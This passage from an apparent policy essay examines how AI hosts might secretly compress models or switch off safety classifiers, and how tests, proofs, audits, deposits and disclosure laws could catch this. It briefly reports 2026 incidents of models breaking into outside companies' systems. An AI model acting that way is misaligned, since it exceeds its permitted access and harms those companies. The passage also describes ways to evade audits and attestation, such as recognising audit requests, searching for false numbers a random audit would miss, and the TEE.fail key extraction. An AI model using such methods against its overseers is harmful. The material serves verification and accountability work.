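Everything so far concerns whether the model has changed. A user who wants to know whether it has become less safe has to count failures, and rare failures require large samples. To compare two failure rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, a tester needs about

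*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

answers from each service. The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Change | Answers needed from each service |
|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests fall from 60% to 40% | About 95 |
| Refusals of harmful requests fall from 95% to 90% | About 430 |
| Harmful answers rise from 1% to 2% | About 2,300 |
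| Harmful answers rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | About 235,000 |

When a low failure rate doubles, the formula simplifies to about 24/*p*₁. The tester therefore needs enough prompts to see about 24 failures from the sound service and 47 from the degraded one.

A change of model is much easier to detect than a change in the rate of rare failures, because almost every answer gives some evidence about which model wrote it. Parikh needed 40 one-word answers, and Gao and colleagues needed 250 short passages from each source. In a test for rare failures, nearly all answers are harmless and give almost no evidence about the difference in safety.

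The tester also has to decide which answers are harmful. An AI judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would produce about 235 false alarms in a sample of 235,000, far more than the 24 or 47 real failures. To detect the same difference despite these errors, the tester would need about 1.8 million answers from each service. People could check the flagged answers, but this would add labor costs.

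Users can run a much smaller test if they send deliberately harmful requests, because failures are then more common. Kadadekar found that refusals fell by 21 percentage points in a compressed copy of Llama 3.2 3B, and detecting a fall that large would take fewer than 100 requests. But such a test covers only the kinds of harm the tester thought of.

Customers can still test whether a provider is serving the original model. If a test suggests it isn't, the original's safety results may no longer apply. These tests don't show whether safety has fallen, though, because compression can make a model refuse either less or more.

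### Models without public weights

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2, but they can check a reseller against the developer's own service. Wang and colleagues tried this approach with nine OpenAI models. Their test distinguished every pair of different models and found no difference when it compared a model with itself. Zhang and colleagues similarly used an equality test on unofficial resellers, but they warn that passing it does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

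Users have no comparable reference for the developer's own service. They can save answers today and compare them with answers next month, which may reveal that something has changed. But if the developer was already serving a compressed copy when users saved the first answers, both samples will come from that copy and look alike. If the samples do differ, the developer could also have improved the model, fixed a bug or changed the system prompt, and the comparison will not show the cause.

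Even with access to the weights, users cannot always tell what a developer is serving. One of Parikh's two unresolved cases was Mistral's own service for Mistral Small 3.2. In two of three runs, its answers most resembled those of a later Mistral model. Mistral might have been serving the later model under the old name, or Mistral Small 3.2 with 12 tokens of added text. The token counts fit both explanations.

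*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many auditing methods need access that users of hosted services don't have. It proposes checking a model's identity through the reasoning summaries that some closed services already provide. Outsiders would need the developer's cooperation to get stronger evidence, such as cryptographic or hardware proof of which model ran.

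### Who could run the tests

Most customers have little reason to test a provider on their own, because they would pay the full cost of a result that benefits every other customer too. Sharing the work would help, because one laboratory could measure the original model once and reuse the results for each host. If it knew the original's failure rate precisely, it would need about 99,000 answers from each host, instead of 235,000, to detect a rise from 1 to 2 failures per 10,000 answers.

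Resellers are well placed to check which model a host is serving. Parikh's audit of OpenRouter took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20, or less than eight cents per service. OpenRouter's records also contained the token counts that exposed the supposed Llama 4 Maverick, so it could have found the mismatch by routinely comparing hosts, without sending test requests. But resellers earn money from the hosts' traffic, so they might hesitate to publish results that drive customers away.

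Developers of open models can supply the reference, as Moonshot does for Kimi, but they often compete with the hosts they test. Large customers could share results with each other, though many would not want to share their prompts. Public bodies such as AISI have an advantage in safety testing because they can count harm to people who are not customers. Any tester would have to repeat the tests, since a host can change its configuration the day after passing.

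Regular tests could change a provider's incentives even if they catch only large drops in safety. In the earlier invented example, switching to a compressed copy that refused less often saved the provider $500,000 a month, against an expected loss of only $24,500. If someone published a monthly refusal test with an 80% chance of catching the drop, the expected loss would rise to $3.92 million, and the switch would no longer be profitable.

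## Can proofs, prices or contracts keep a provider honest?

Outside testers infer a provider's configuration from the model's answers. A cooperating provider can supply more direct evidence, and a contract can change what the provider gains by cheating. The table compares three kinds of evidence.

| Method | What it shows | Who can check it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Which software the machine loaded | Anyone who trusts the chip's manufacturer | A few percent of the provider's capacity |
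| Cryptographic proof | That an answer follows from a particular set of weights | Anyone, without trusting the hardware | Far more computation than the answer itself |
| Recomputation | That sampled answers match a trusted copy of the model | Someone who has the weights | Rerunning the sample |

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a machine that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. When it starts, the hardware computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the loaded software and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A customer who knows the hash of the promised software can check whether the two hashes match. This process is called remote attestation. If the software accepts only one set of weights, the attestation covers the weights too.

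The protection slows a service only slightly when engineers set it up well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same server with the protection on and off. A well-configured service lost about 1% to 3% of its output, while standard software lost 30% to 40% in some set-ups. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but not security. On Nvidia's older H100 chip, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a loss of 4% to 8%. Even a 3% loss matters to a host with a thin margin. The host in the earlier example, which spends $1 million a month on computing, would lose about $30,000 of its $50,000 monthly profit.

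The main weakness is physical access. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a server's processor and its memory. They could then extract the keys that sign attestations and run AI workloads without the protection. A provider that owns its servers has this access. Attestations from a host that rents servers from a cloud company deserve more trust because the host usually lacks it.

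Who does the checking also matters. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Google's Private AI Compute gives a server its credentials only if its attestation matches Google's internal reference values. This check guards against tampering but doesn't by itself show a customer which model ran. Tsyrulnikov's *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (2026) proposes a signed receipt that outsiders can check, which ties the model's identity to hashes of the prompt and the answer. The proposal is one engineer's draft and not yet a standard.

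### Cryptographic proof

With a cryptographic proof, the customer doesn't have to trust any chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of weights. For each answer, it computes a proof that those weights produce that answer from the customer's prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights.

Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of the model and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

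Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. That is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because of a faster chip. At that rate, proving 1,000 tokens takes about 15 to 24 seconds. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second could do the ordinary arithmetic for those tokens in about 0.16 seconds, so the proof takes roughly 100 times as long. Sable doesn't hide the weights, but FlashProve does, at a similar speed per active parameter. The startup Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model in August 2026, which is in the same range.

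A provider can save time by proving only part of the computation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, split a run of Llama 2 70B into 163 pieces. The provider commits to the numbers that pass between the pieces before the auditor chooses which pieces the provider must prove. The auditor always chooses the first and last pieces, and picks three more at random from the remaining 161. Proving these five pieces took 21 minutes.

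If only one of those 161 pieces is wrong, an auditor who picks three at random has a 1.9% chance of finding it. But a provider that runs a cheaper model would get most of the pieces wrong. If half of them are wrong, three random picks include at least one wrong piece 87% of the time. The provider has to commit to its numbers before it can see the selection. Otherwise it could try different false numbers until the selection missed them, and on the small model GPT-2 each try took 12.5 milliseconds.

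The proof also covers a slightly different model from the one most customers use, because Lim and Yong's system replaces the usual arithmetic with a fixed-point version. For a small Llama-style model, the two versions gave the same most likely next token about 85% of the time. A commitment also "binds particular weights, not a marketing name", as Lim and Yong put it, so someone still has to confirm that the committed weights are those of the advertised model.

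### Recomputing a sample

The simplest check is to run the same prompt through a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers, but honest servers rarely give identical results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its top-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers.

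Their method tolerates this noise. To choose a token, a server typically adds random noise to the model's score for each candidate and takes the highest total. If the provider and the checker agree on the random seed, they add the same noise. The checker then measures how far the provider's token falls short of the checker's own highest total:

gap = highest total − total of the provider's token.

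In an invented example, the checker's totals are 7.31 for "contract" and 7.29 for "agreement". If the provider wrote "agreement", the gap is only 0.02, which rounding could explain. A gap of 1.5 would be suspicious, especially if similar gaps kept appearing.

Over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. The equality test that Gao and colleagues ran on hosts in 2024 was less sensitive, though it used up to 12,500 tokens from each service. The provider does no extra computation, and the checker can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as a model can write one. The law firm could already use this method on its Llama host by turning off random sampling, which removes the need for a shared seed. Small changes in settings are harder to detect if the host and the checker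 use different chips.

Engineers can also remove the noise. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes programs that always add numbers in the same order. These programs slow matrix multiplication by about 20%, and their results are identical only on the same type of chip. *Vosti* (2026) also produces identical results, at speeds comparable to ordinary serving software when most of the work is generating answers. *LLM-42* (2026) saves computation by enforcing identical results only for requests that need them, such as audits. This is a drawback for catching cheating, because the provider may infer that a request for identical results is a test.

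All of these checks require the weights, which developers of closed models won't share. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a compromise in which the customer rechecks random blocks of the computation inside secure hardware.

### Auditing a closed model

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines random audits with proofs so that a developer can keep its weights private. An audit has four steps.

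1. The provider commits to the full-precision version of the model it claims to serve.
2. With each answer, it also commits to the scores from which it chose the tokens.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. Once it has an answer, it identifies itself and demands a proof.
4. The provider proves how far its scores were from those of the full-precision model. Ordinary rounding produces small differences, while compression or a different model produces more large ones.

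The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The auditor must be honest, the provider must be unable to recognise its requests, and the provider must be out to save money and cheat on at least 10% of requests. If an audit exposes a dishonest answer only 1% of the time, each audited request has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1% chance of exposing the provider. The number of audits needed for a 95% chance of catching it is

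ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000.

A provider that cheats on 1% of requests would require about 30,000.

In experiments on four open models, an audit flagged 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from 8-bit copies of 16-bit models, and 42% to 99% of answers from smaller models. Fewer than one honest answer in 100,000 should trigger a false alarm, according to a statistical estimate. To protect honest providers further, Guo and colleagues suggest rejecting a provider only after four flags in a day's 3,000 audits. Under that rule, the auditor would catch the 10% cheat on about a third of days, and almost certainly within a month.

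Recording the scores reduced the provider's output by at most 1%, but producing the proofs was slow. The prototype produced them in a protected area of an ordinary processor, though the method doesn't require secure hardware in principle. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, so 3,000 audits would take as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million requests. That is less than 0.3% of the daily load for a service that handles a billion requests a day, but a host with 100,000 a day would spend at least 12 times as long on proofs as on its customers' requests. Small hosts would need fewer audits or faster proofs.

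### Proving that a safeguard ran

A separate classifier doesn't change the model's scores, so a provider could switch off all of its classifiers and still pass every IMMACULATE audit. Proof that the right weights ran therefore doesn't reveal some of the cost cuts that matter most for safety.

A provider can prove separately that a safeguard ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts a publicly available safeguard and a small controlling program inside secure hardware. Every request and answer passes through this program, which produces a signed record containing hashes of the program and the exchange. The rest of the agent stays private. In tests, the check caught every attempt to alter the safeguard, the record or the answer. Responses took 34% longer on average, a far larger slowdown than protecting a model on a modern chip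 causes.

Jin and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the safeguards they tested, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. A dishonest developer can also study a public safeguard and practise getting round it. The test system reached Llama Guard through OpenRouter, so the record shows that the program called the service but not which copy of Llama Guard answered, and the customer must still trust a host.

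The complete configuration may also be unsafe even if the provider runs it exactly as promised. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that attestation can show that an approved model ran, but not that the model is good. An approved 4-bit copy that refuses fewer harmful requests than the original will still produce a valid attestation.

Proofs are more useful when combined with safety tests. A laboratory could test one configuration, including its precision, system prompt, minimum reasoning effort and classifiers, and publish the results with the configuration's hash. Customers whose answers carry the same hash would then know that the results apply to the service they are using.

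### Prices that don't reward padding

Proofs are unnecessary where a provider has nothing to gain by lying. Under per-token pricing, however, a provider can charge more by reporting "Damascus" as four tokens instead of two. Artola Velasco and colleagues considered making providers publish their token probabilities, so that customers could challenge unlikely ways of splitting the text into tokens. But a simple algorithm still found longer splits that looked plausible, and running it cost less than the extra revenue it brought in.

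They propose charging per character instead. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider splits it, so the provider gains nothing by misreporting the split. They also prove that if a bill adds up a price for each token, only prices proportional to the number of characters remove the incentive to misreport. A provider can keep its average margin by dividing its old price per token by the average number of characters in a token. At four characters per token, for example, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. Its margin would vary from text to text, because a short token costs as much to generate as a long one but earns less.

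Customers can count the characters only in text they can see, so a provider could exaggerate hidden reasoning under either system.

A follow-up, *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), keeps per-token prices and adds a trusted auditor who knows the model's token probabilities. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use to write the same text and subtracts this from the number billed to get the excess, *E*. The auditor keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ*E* after each answer, where λ sets how strongly each answer counts. If the provider is honest, the excess averages zero. The auditor flags the provider if the score exceeds 20, which keeps the chance of wrongly flagging an honest one below 5%. With λ = 0.05 and one extra token per answer, the score passes 20 after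 62 answers. In the paper's experiments, the auditor caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers.

Bills are harder to check when a reseller stands between the customer and the host. The reseller could charge twice for one call and leave out another, so that the total still looks right. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the customer signs a list of permitted models and a spending limit, and the reseller and the host both sign each call. An auditor then matches every call to exactly one receipt. The scheme adds 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request.

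Better billing prevents overcharging but does little to prevent undertreatment, because a host can still compress the model or switch off a classifier without changing the bill. Paying for measured results, as in the computing auction, can discourage a host from using a weaker model, but only if that model does worse on the qualities being measured.

### Deposits

A provider can also put down money that it loses if an auditor catches it cheating. Suppose the auditor checks a share *c* of requests, a provider caught cheating forfeits a share α of its deposit *S*, and each dishonest answer saves it *D*. In a single round, cheating doesn't pay if

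*c* × α × *S* ≥ *D*.

If 1% of requests are checked and a provider caught cheating loses a fifth of its deposit, the deposit must be at least 500 times what the provider saves by cheating on one request.

That isn't enough to deter continual cheating, because the penalties shrink. Shang and colleagues show that the condition must then be at least as strict as

*c* × α × *S* ≥ *D* × [1 + *dc*α/(1 − *d*)],

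where *d* is the discount factor per round. With the same checks and penalty, the deposit must be 20% larger if *d* is 0.99 and three times as large if it is 0.999. This reverses the usual effect of patience. A provider that expects to stay in business for years has more reputation to protect, but it also has more time to profit after its deposit has shrunk.

Taking the whole deposit at the first offence solves this and makes the single-round condition sufficient. But it also punishes honest providers for false alarms. If an honest host answers a million requests a day, an auditor checks 1% of them, and one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the host would lose its entire deposit every ten days on average. This is one reason to want identical results from every honest server. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a deposit-based service that settles disputes by rerunning the request, and it treats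 even a one-bit difference as a serious problem.

Shang and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the auditor checks more often after suspicious signs, takes a larger share of the deposit from providers with a bad record, and can still penalise a provider for some time after it asks to withdraw. In simulations with deliberately weak starting penalties, this reduced the profit from the strongest forms of cheating by 31% to 54%, so some cheating was still profitable. With starting penalties closer to those of existing services, providers that cheated and then left lost money on average.

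Unlike lost reputation, a forfeited deposit costs the provider money even if its customers don't care about the people harmed. The deposit needed to deter cheating depends on how likely the checks are to catch it. In the earlier example, a compressed copy that refused less often saved the provider $500,000 a month and had a 0.5% monthly chance of discovery. If a caught provider forfeited its whole deposit, the deposit would have to be $100 million. With a monthly refusal test that catches the drop 80% of the time, $625,000 would be enough. The services that Shang and colleagues studied check whether the right model ran, so their deposits would not deter a provider from switching off a classifier.

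### Selling the cheaper version openly

A provider can also sell the cheaper variant under a separate name. In *Damaged Goods* (1996), the economists Deneckere and McAfee studied companies that deliberately make a worse version of a product to sell at a lower price. IBM, for instance, sold a cheaper laser printer that was its standard model slowed from ten pages a minute to five. Deneckere and McAfee showed that this practice can benefit the seller and every buyer.

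Suppose a business values the full model at $10 and a compressed copy at $4, while a student values them at $4 and $3. The full model costs the provider $2 to run and the copy costs $1. If the provider sells only the full model, it earns the most by charging $10 and serving only the business, for a profit of $8. If it also sells the copy for $3, it has to lower the price of the full model to $9, because the business would otherwise gain more by buying the copy. The provider now earns $9, the business saves $1, and the student gets a service worth its price.

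A provider with open tiers can still sell the compressed copy to the business as the full model, but the tiers specify what each customer should get, so an auditor has something definite to check. They also let an honest host compete on price without hiding its compression.

A visible effort setting also lets customers decide whether to reduce the model's effort, which the provider might otherwise do secretly. The default still matters because many customers never change it, as Anthropic found with Claude Code.

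Customers who choose a cheaper setting may also put other people at risk, because a model may miss disguised harmful requests at low effort, as gpt-oss did. A customer who wants help with a fraud would take the cheaper setting, and an honest customer who only wants quick summaries has little reason to pay for the safer one. A warranty wouldn't change this, because it would compensate the customer, not the victim of the fraud. A provider can let customers choose their precision and effort while running the same classifiers at every price. With the newest designs, the classifiers add about 1% to the cost of running a text model.

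## Which disclosure rules would counter the incentive?

A customer can choose between a full service and a cheaper one only if the provider describes both truthfully. In 1981, two economists argued that competition should push sellers to do this even without a law.

### Why silence should look bad

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, assumed that a seller can keep quiet about quality but can't lie about it. In a hypothetical market, five hosts serve versions of a model worth 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 cents per million tokens to buyers. If all five keep quiet, buyers pay the average, 60 cents. The two best hosts then disclose what they serve, because they can charge 70 and 80 cents. The average value of the silent hosts falls to 50 cents, so the 60-cent host discloses too, and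 the 50-cent host follows. Only the worst host stays silent, and buyers can infer its quality from its silence. Economists call this unraveling.

Unraveling depends on several conditions, most of which fail for AI safety. One is that disclosure must be cheap. If it costs *c* per million tokens, a host whose version is worth *v* discloses only when *v* − *c* exceeds the price it could charge without disclosing. If disclosure costs 6 cents, the 50-cent host stays silent because it would keep 44 cents after disclosing but can charge 45 cents without doing so.

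Buyers must also be able to check the claims, and an ordinary answer doesn't show whether a classifier ran. If hosts can lie without penalty, they will all claim to run one, and buyers won't be able to tell which claims are true.

Buyers also have to understand the claims. In Kadadekar's tests, two of the 4-bit formats often weakened refusals and a third format did not, so a buyer who treats them all alike does not reward a careful host for choosing the safer one.

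The argument also holds only if sellers know their own quality, and a host that has never tested its model's refusals has no results to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that when buyers can't tell ignorance from concealment, sellers with bad news can stay silent and pass for sellers with no news. A host may then prefer not to test at all, so a safety disclosure rule needs to require testing too.

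Even if all of this worked, disclosure would counter the incentive only if buyers cared about the harm. Suppose two hosts serve equally good answers worth 70 cents, and one spends an extra cent on safeguards that mainly protect strangers. If buyers will pay either host 70 cents, the safer host gains nothing by disclosing its safeguards and may lose customers who want fewer checks. Buyers therefore can't infer poor safeguards from a host's silence, so unraveling never starts.

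### What restaurant grades achieved

If sellers won't disclose quality, a government can make them. The best-known example is from Los Angeles County, where inspectors already scored restaurants for hygiene. In 1998 the county began turning the scores into letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that scores rose, that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

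The health result has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used better data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began. Illness then also fell in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading.

Higher scores don't prove that kitchens got cleaner either, because inspectors may become more generous when a grade affects a restaurant's income. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A.

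The evidence that customers respond to a simple, visible grade is therefore stronger than the evidence that grading makes anyone safer. AI customers would probably respond less than diners do, because a diner who picks a clean restaurant protects himself, while a law firm that picks a host with a high refusal rate mostly protects other people. Los Angeles also sent inspectors to every kitchen, and most AI hosts have no equivalent inspections.

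### What a provider would have to disclose

A useful disclosure would describe the whole serving configuration, because a provider can save money on any part of it. The table lists seven items to disclose, who could check each one, and what an attacker or a rival might learn from it.

| Item | Who could check it | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | Anyone with the weights; an auditor for closed models | When a developer changes its model |
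| Precision of weights and attention cache | Outside testers for open models; an auditor for closed ones | Part of the provider's costs |
| Reasoning effort | Customers, roughly, from token counts; an auditor from server settings | How the provider trades cost against quality |
| Active safeguards | An auditor, or anyone if secure hardware signs a record | Subjects that no safeguard covers |
| Notice of rerouting | Customers can see a notice, but only server logs show a missing one | Which requests set off a safeguard |
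| Dated log of changes | Testers who repeat the same prompts every week | When a new and possibly faulty safeguard went live |
| Safety tests of this configuration | A laboratory that repeats them | Subjects on which the model is weak |

A fixed version matters because a model's name can be an alias, a label that the provider can later point at a different model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* is a guide for businesses that connect their own software. It warns customers approved for OpenAI's cybersecurity models that the model behind an alias can change and depends on their access. It also notes that the safeguards on this service differ from those in Codex. A list of safeguards therefore has to cover each product separately, even when the products use the same model.

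Details of the safeguards would help attackers most. A provider could publish which subjects its classifiers cover and what share of traffic they check, and give the thresholds only to an auditor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) already discloses some details of this kind. It explains that Sol and Terra run with classifiers that read the model's activations and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. Rivals might learn something from the precision and effort settings, but hosts on OpenRouter already publish their precision and still compete.

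The last item is the most valuable for safety, and providers can produce it far more easily than outsiders can. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the final answer in each, and used automatic labels to count policy violations. It then compared the results with the same simulation for GPT-5.5. The forecast share of answers with prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and the share with prohibited mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. An outside tester would need roughly 235,000 answers from each model to reliably detect the increase in prohibited sexual content. A provider could run the same comparison before it compresses a model or lowers its effort setting, and publish the result in its log.

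With a mandatory log, a provider that wanted to hide a switch to a compressed copy would also have to publish a false log instead of just keeping quiet. Employees who saw nothing wrong with an efficiency measure may object to a lie. In the earlier example, a compressed copy with fewer refusals saved $500,000 a month against an expected loss of $24,500. If lying raised the monthly chance of discovery from 0.5% to 5%, and the share of customers who would leave from 10% to 30%, the expected loss would be $735,000 and the cut would no longer be profitable. These figures are invented, but they show that a log can deter a cut even if few customers care about refusals, provided they care about being lied to.

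### Whether American state laws reach later changes

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of the largest models. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The act doesn't define that phrase, but it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is substantial.

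A developer could decide that compressing a model counts as modifying it, or that only new training does. Lowering the default reasoning effort or switching off a separate classifier leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer could plausibly treat neither as a modification. The report the act requires covers matters such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. The act doesn't require developers to disclose the model's precision, its reasoning effort or which safeguards are running.

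The law's rules on frameworks cover more than its rules on reports. A large developer must comply with its own framework and publish any material change to it, with a justification, within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it carries out the framework. A developer that commits in its framework to using a classifier for biological weapons and then quietly switches it off breaks the law, whether or not the model counts as modified. These rules also give developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since a company that promises only "appropriate mitigations" can cut safeguards much more freely.

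New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended by New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, it has the same trigger for new reports and also lets developers set their own test for a substantial modification. Its framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which leaves a little less room for vagueness than California's wording. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years or after a material change. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but not the model, so it doesn't provide a log of model changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the regulator may add reporting or publication requirements by rule.

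All three state laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. This definition does not cover a weaker response to phishing requests or to someone in a crisis, or any ordinary loss of quality.

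They also don't cover hosts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law excludes companies that only host or build on other companies' models, and California's definition likewise depends on who trained the model. Many open models are also too small to be covered. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Llama 3.3 70B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. The law firm would learn nothing about its host from any of these laws.

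### Who checks the developer

California and New York rely largely on developers to describe themselves accurately. The law firm Akerman notes that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, giving the young auditing industry time to grow. The final act left out this requirement. A bill in the New York State Legislature would add third-party verification.

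Illinois is the first state to require an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's act, SB 315, in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin only in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

The Illinois Senate passed a version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that requires large developers to hire an auditor each year. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and its pay can't depend on the result. It can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The audit report covers whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the state of the developer's internal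 controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An auditor with this access could ask for server records and see when a promised classifier was off. Suppose an annual audit has a 50% chance of finding such a gap, equivalent to about 5.6% a month, compared with 0.1% in the earlier single-classifier example. With a tenth of a $49 million business at stake, the expected loss rises from $4,900 to about $270,000 a month, far more than the $10,000 saved. But the auditor checks compliance with the act, so it may have nothing to report if the framework never mentioned the classifier.

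The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, adds another kind of auditor. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story of 4 December 2026, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to set up a safety team and bring in an outside auditor by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

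These auditors will start work a year before those in Illinois, but their task is less clear. The planned controls concern alignment in critical areas and are meant to stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, a response to the 2026 incidents in which models broke into outside companies' systems. The controls don't obviously include checking whether a company has compressed a model or cut back its classifiers. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

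### The European rules

The EU AI Act comes closer to covering changes made after release. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models, and developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. A developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that other methods are allowed. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

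The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety part of the code, requires suitable safeguards "along the entire model lifecycle". Before release, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report and then keep it up to date. The report includes the system prompt and describes every version on the market or in use, including how the versions differ in their safeguards and risks. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for the model's safety would no longer hold. A careful developer could list heavy compression or a missing classifier among these conditions. But the model description doesn't have to mention precision or reasoning effort by name, and customers don't receive the report.

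The code also gives independent evaluators free access to some models, but this access covers the most capable version on the market and the version of that model with the fewest safeguards. A compressed copy that is slightly less capable and refuses less often could match neither description. If evaluators find a problem, the developer generally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

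The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* requires developers to update a model's documentation for new versions and keep the old documentation for ten years. Companies that build the model into their own products receive the parts meant for them and can ask for more, normally with an answer within 14 days. The chapter only encourages developers to publish any of this. According to a copy of the documentation form from Dastra, a compliance software company, developers are asked for evidence of a model's authenticity where available, such as a hash for downloadable files or a web address for an online service. However, a web address doesn't show which weights the service is running.

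These rules mostly don't apply to hosts either. A company that modifies a model can become responsible for the modification, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Compressing a model uses a tiny fraction of that.

| Rule | Who must comply | What must stay current | Who sees it | Outside check |
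|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of the largest models | Framework; report if "substantially modified" | Public, with redactions | None required |
| New York | Same | Same, plus company details | Mostly public, with redactions | None required |
| Illinois | Same | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | Mostly public, with redactions | Annual audit from 2028 |
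| EU code | Developers that sign | Documentation; safety report for the riskiest models | AI Office; business customers see part | Evaluators for the riskiest models |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls | Not specified | External auditor, with no date to finish |

### What providers disclose voluntarily

Some developers already publish more than these laws require. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, for example, has a change log. On 3 August 2026, almost a month after publication, OpenAI added a dated passage about tests in which an automated attacker tried to plant instructions in the model's input. Such updates keep the document current, but the log can miss changes to the service itself.

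OpenAI also explains in the GPT-5.6 card that it keeps changing its models after launch, so the comparison scores for older models come from recent versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch. The GPT-5.5 scores in this card therefore come from a later version of GPT-5.5 than the scores in GPT-5.5's own card. Comparing the two sets of scores could in principle reveal a decline, but OpenAI warns that its tests and grading change as well.

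OpenAI runs many of the card's safety tests on the model without its production safeguards. This is a sensible way to check that the model behaves well by itself, but these scores would stay the same if OpenAI later switched off every classifier.

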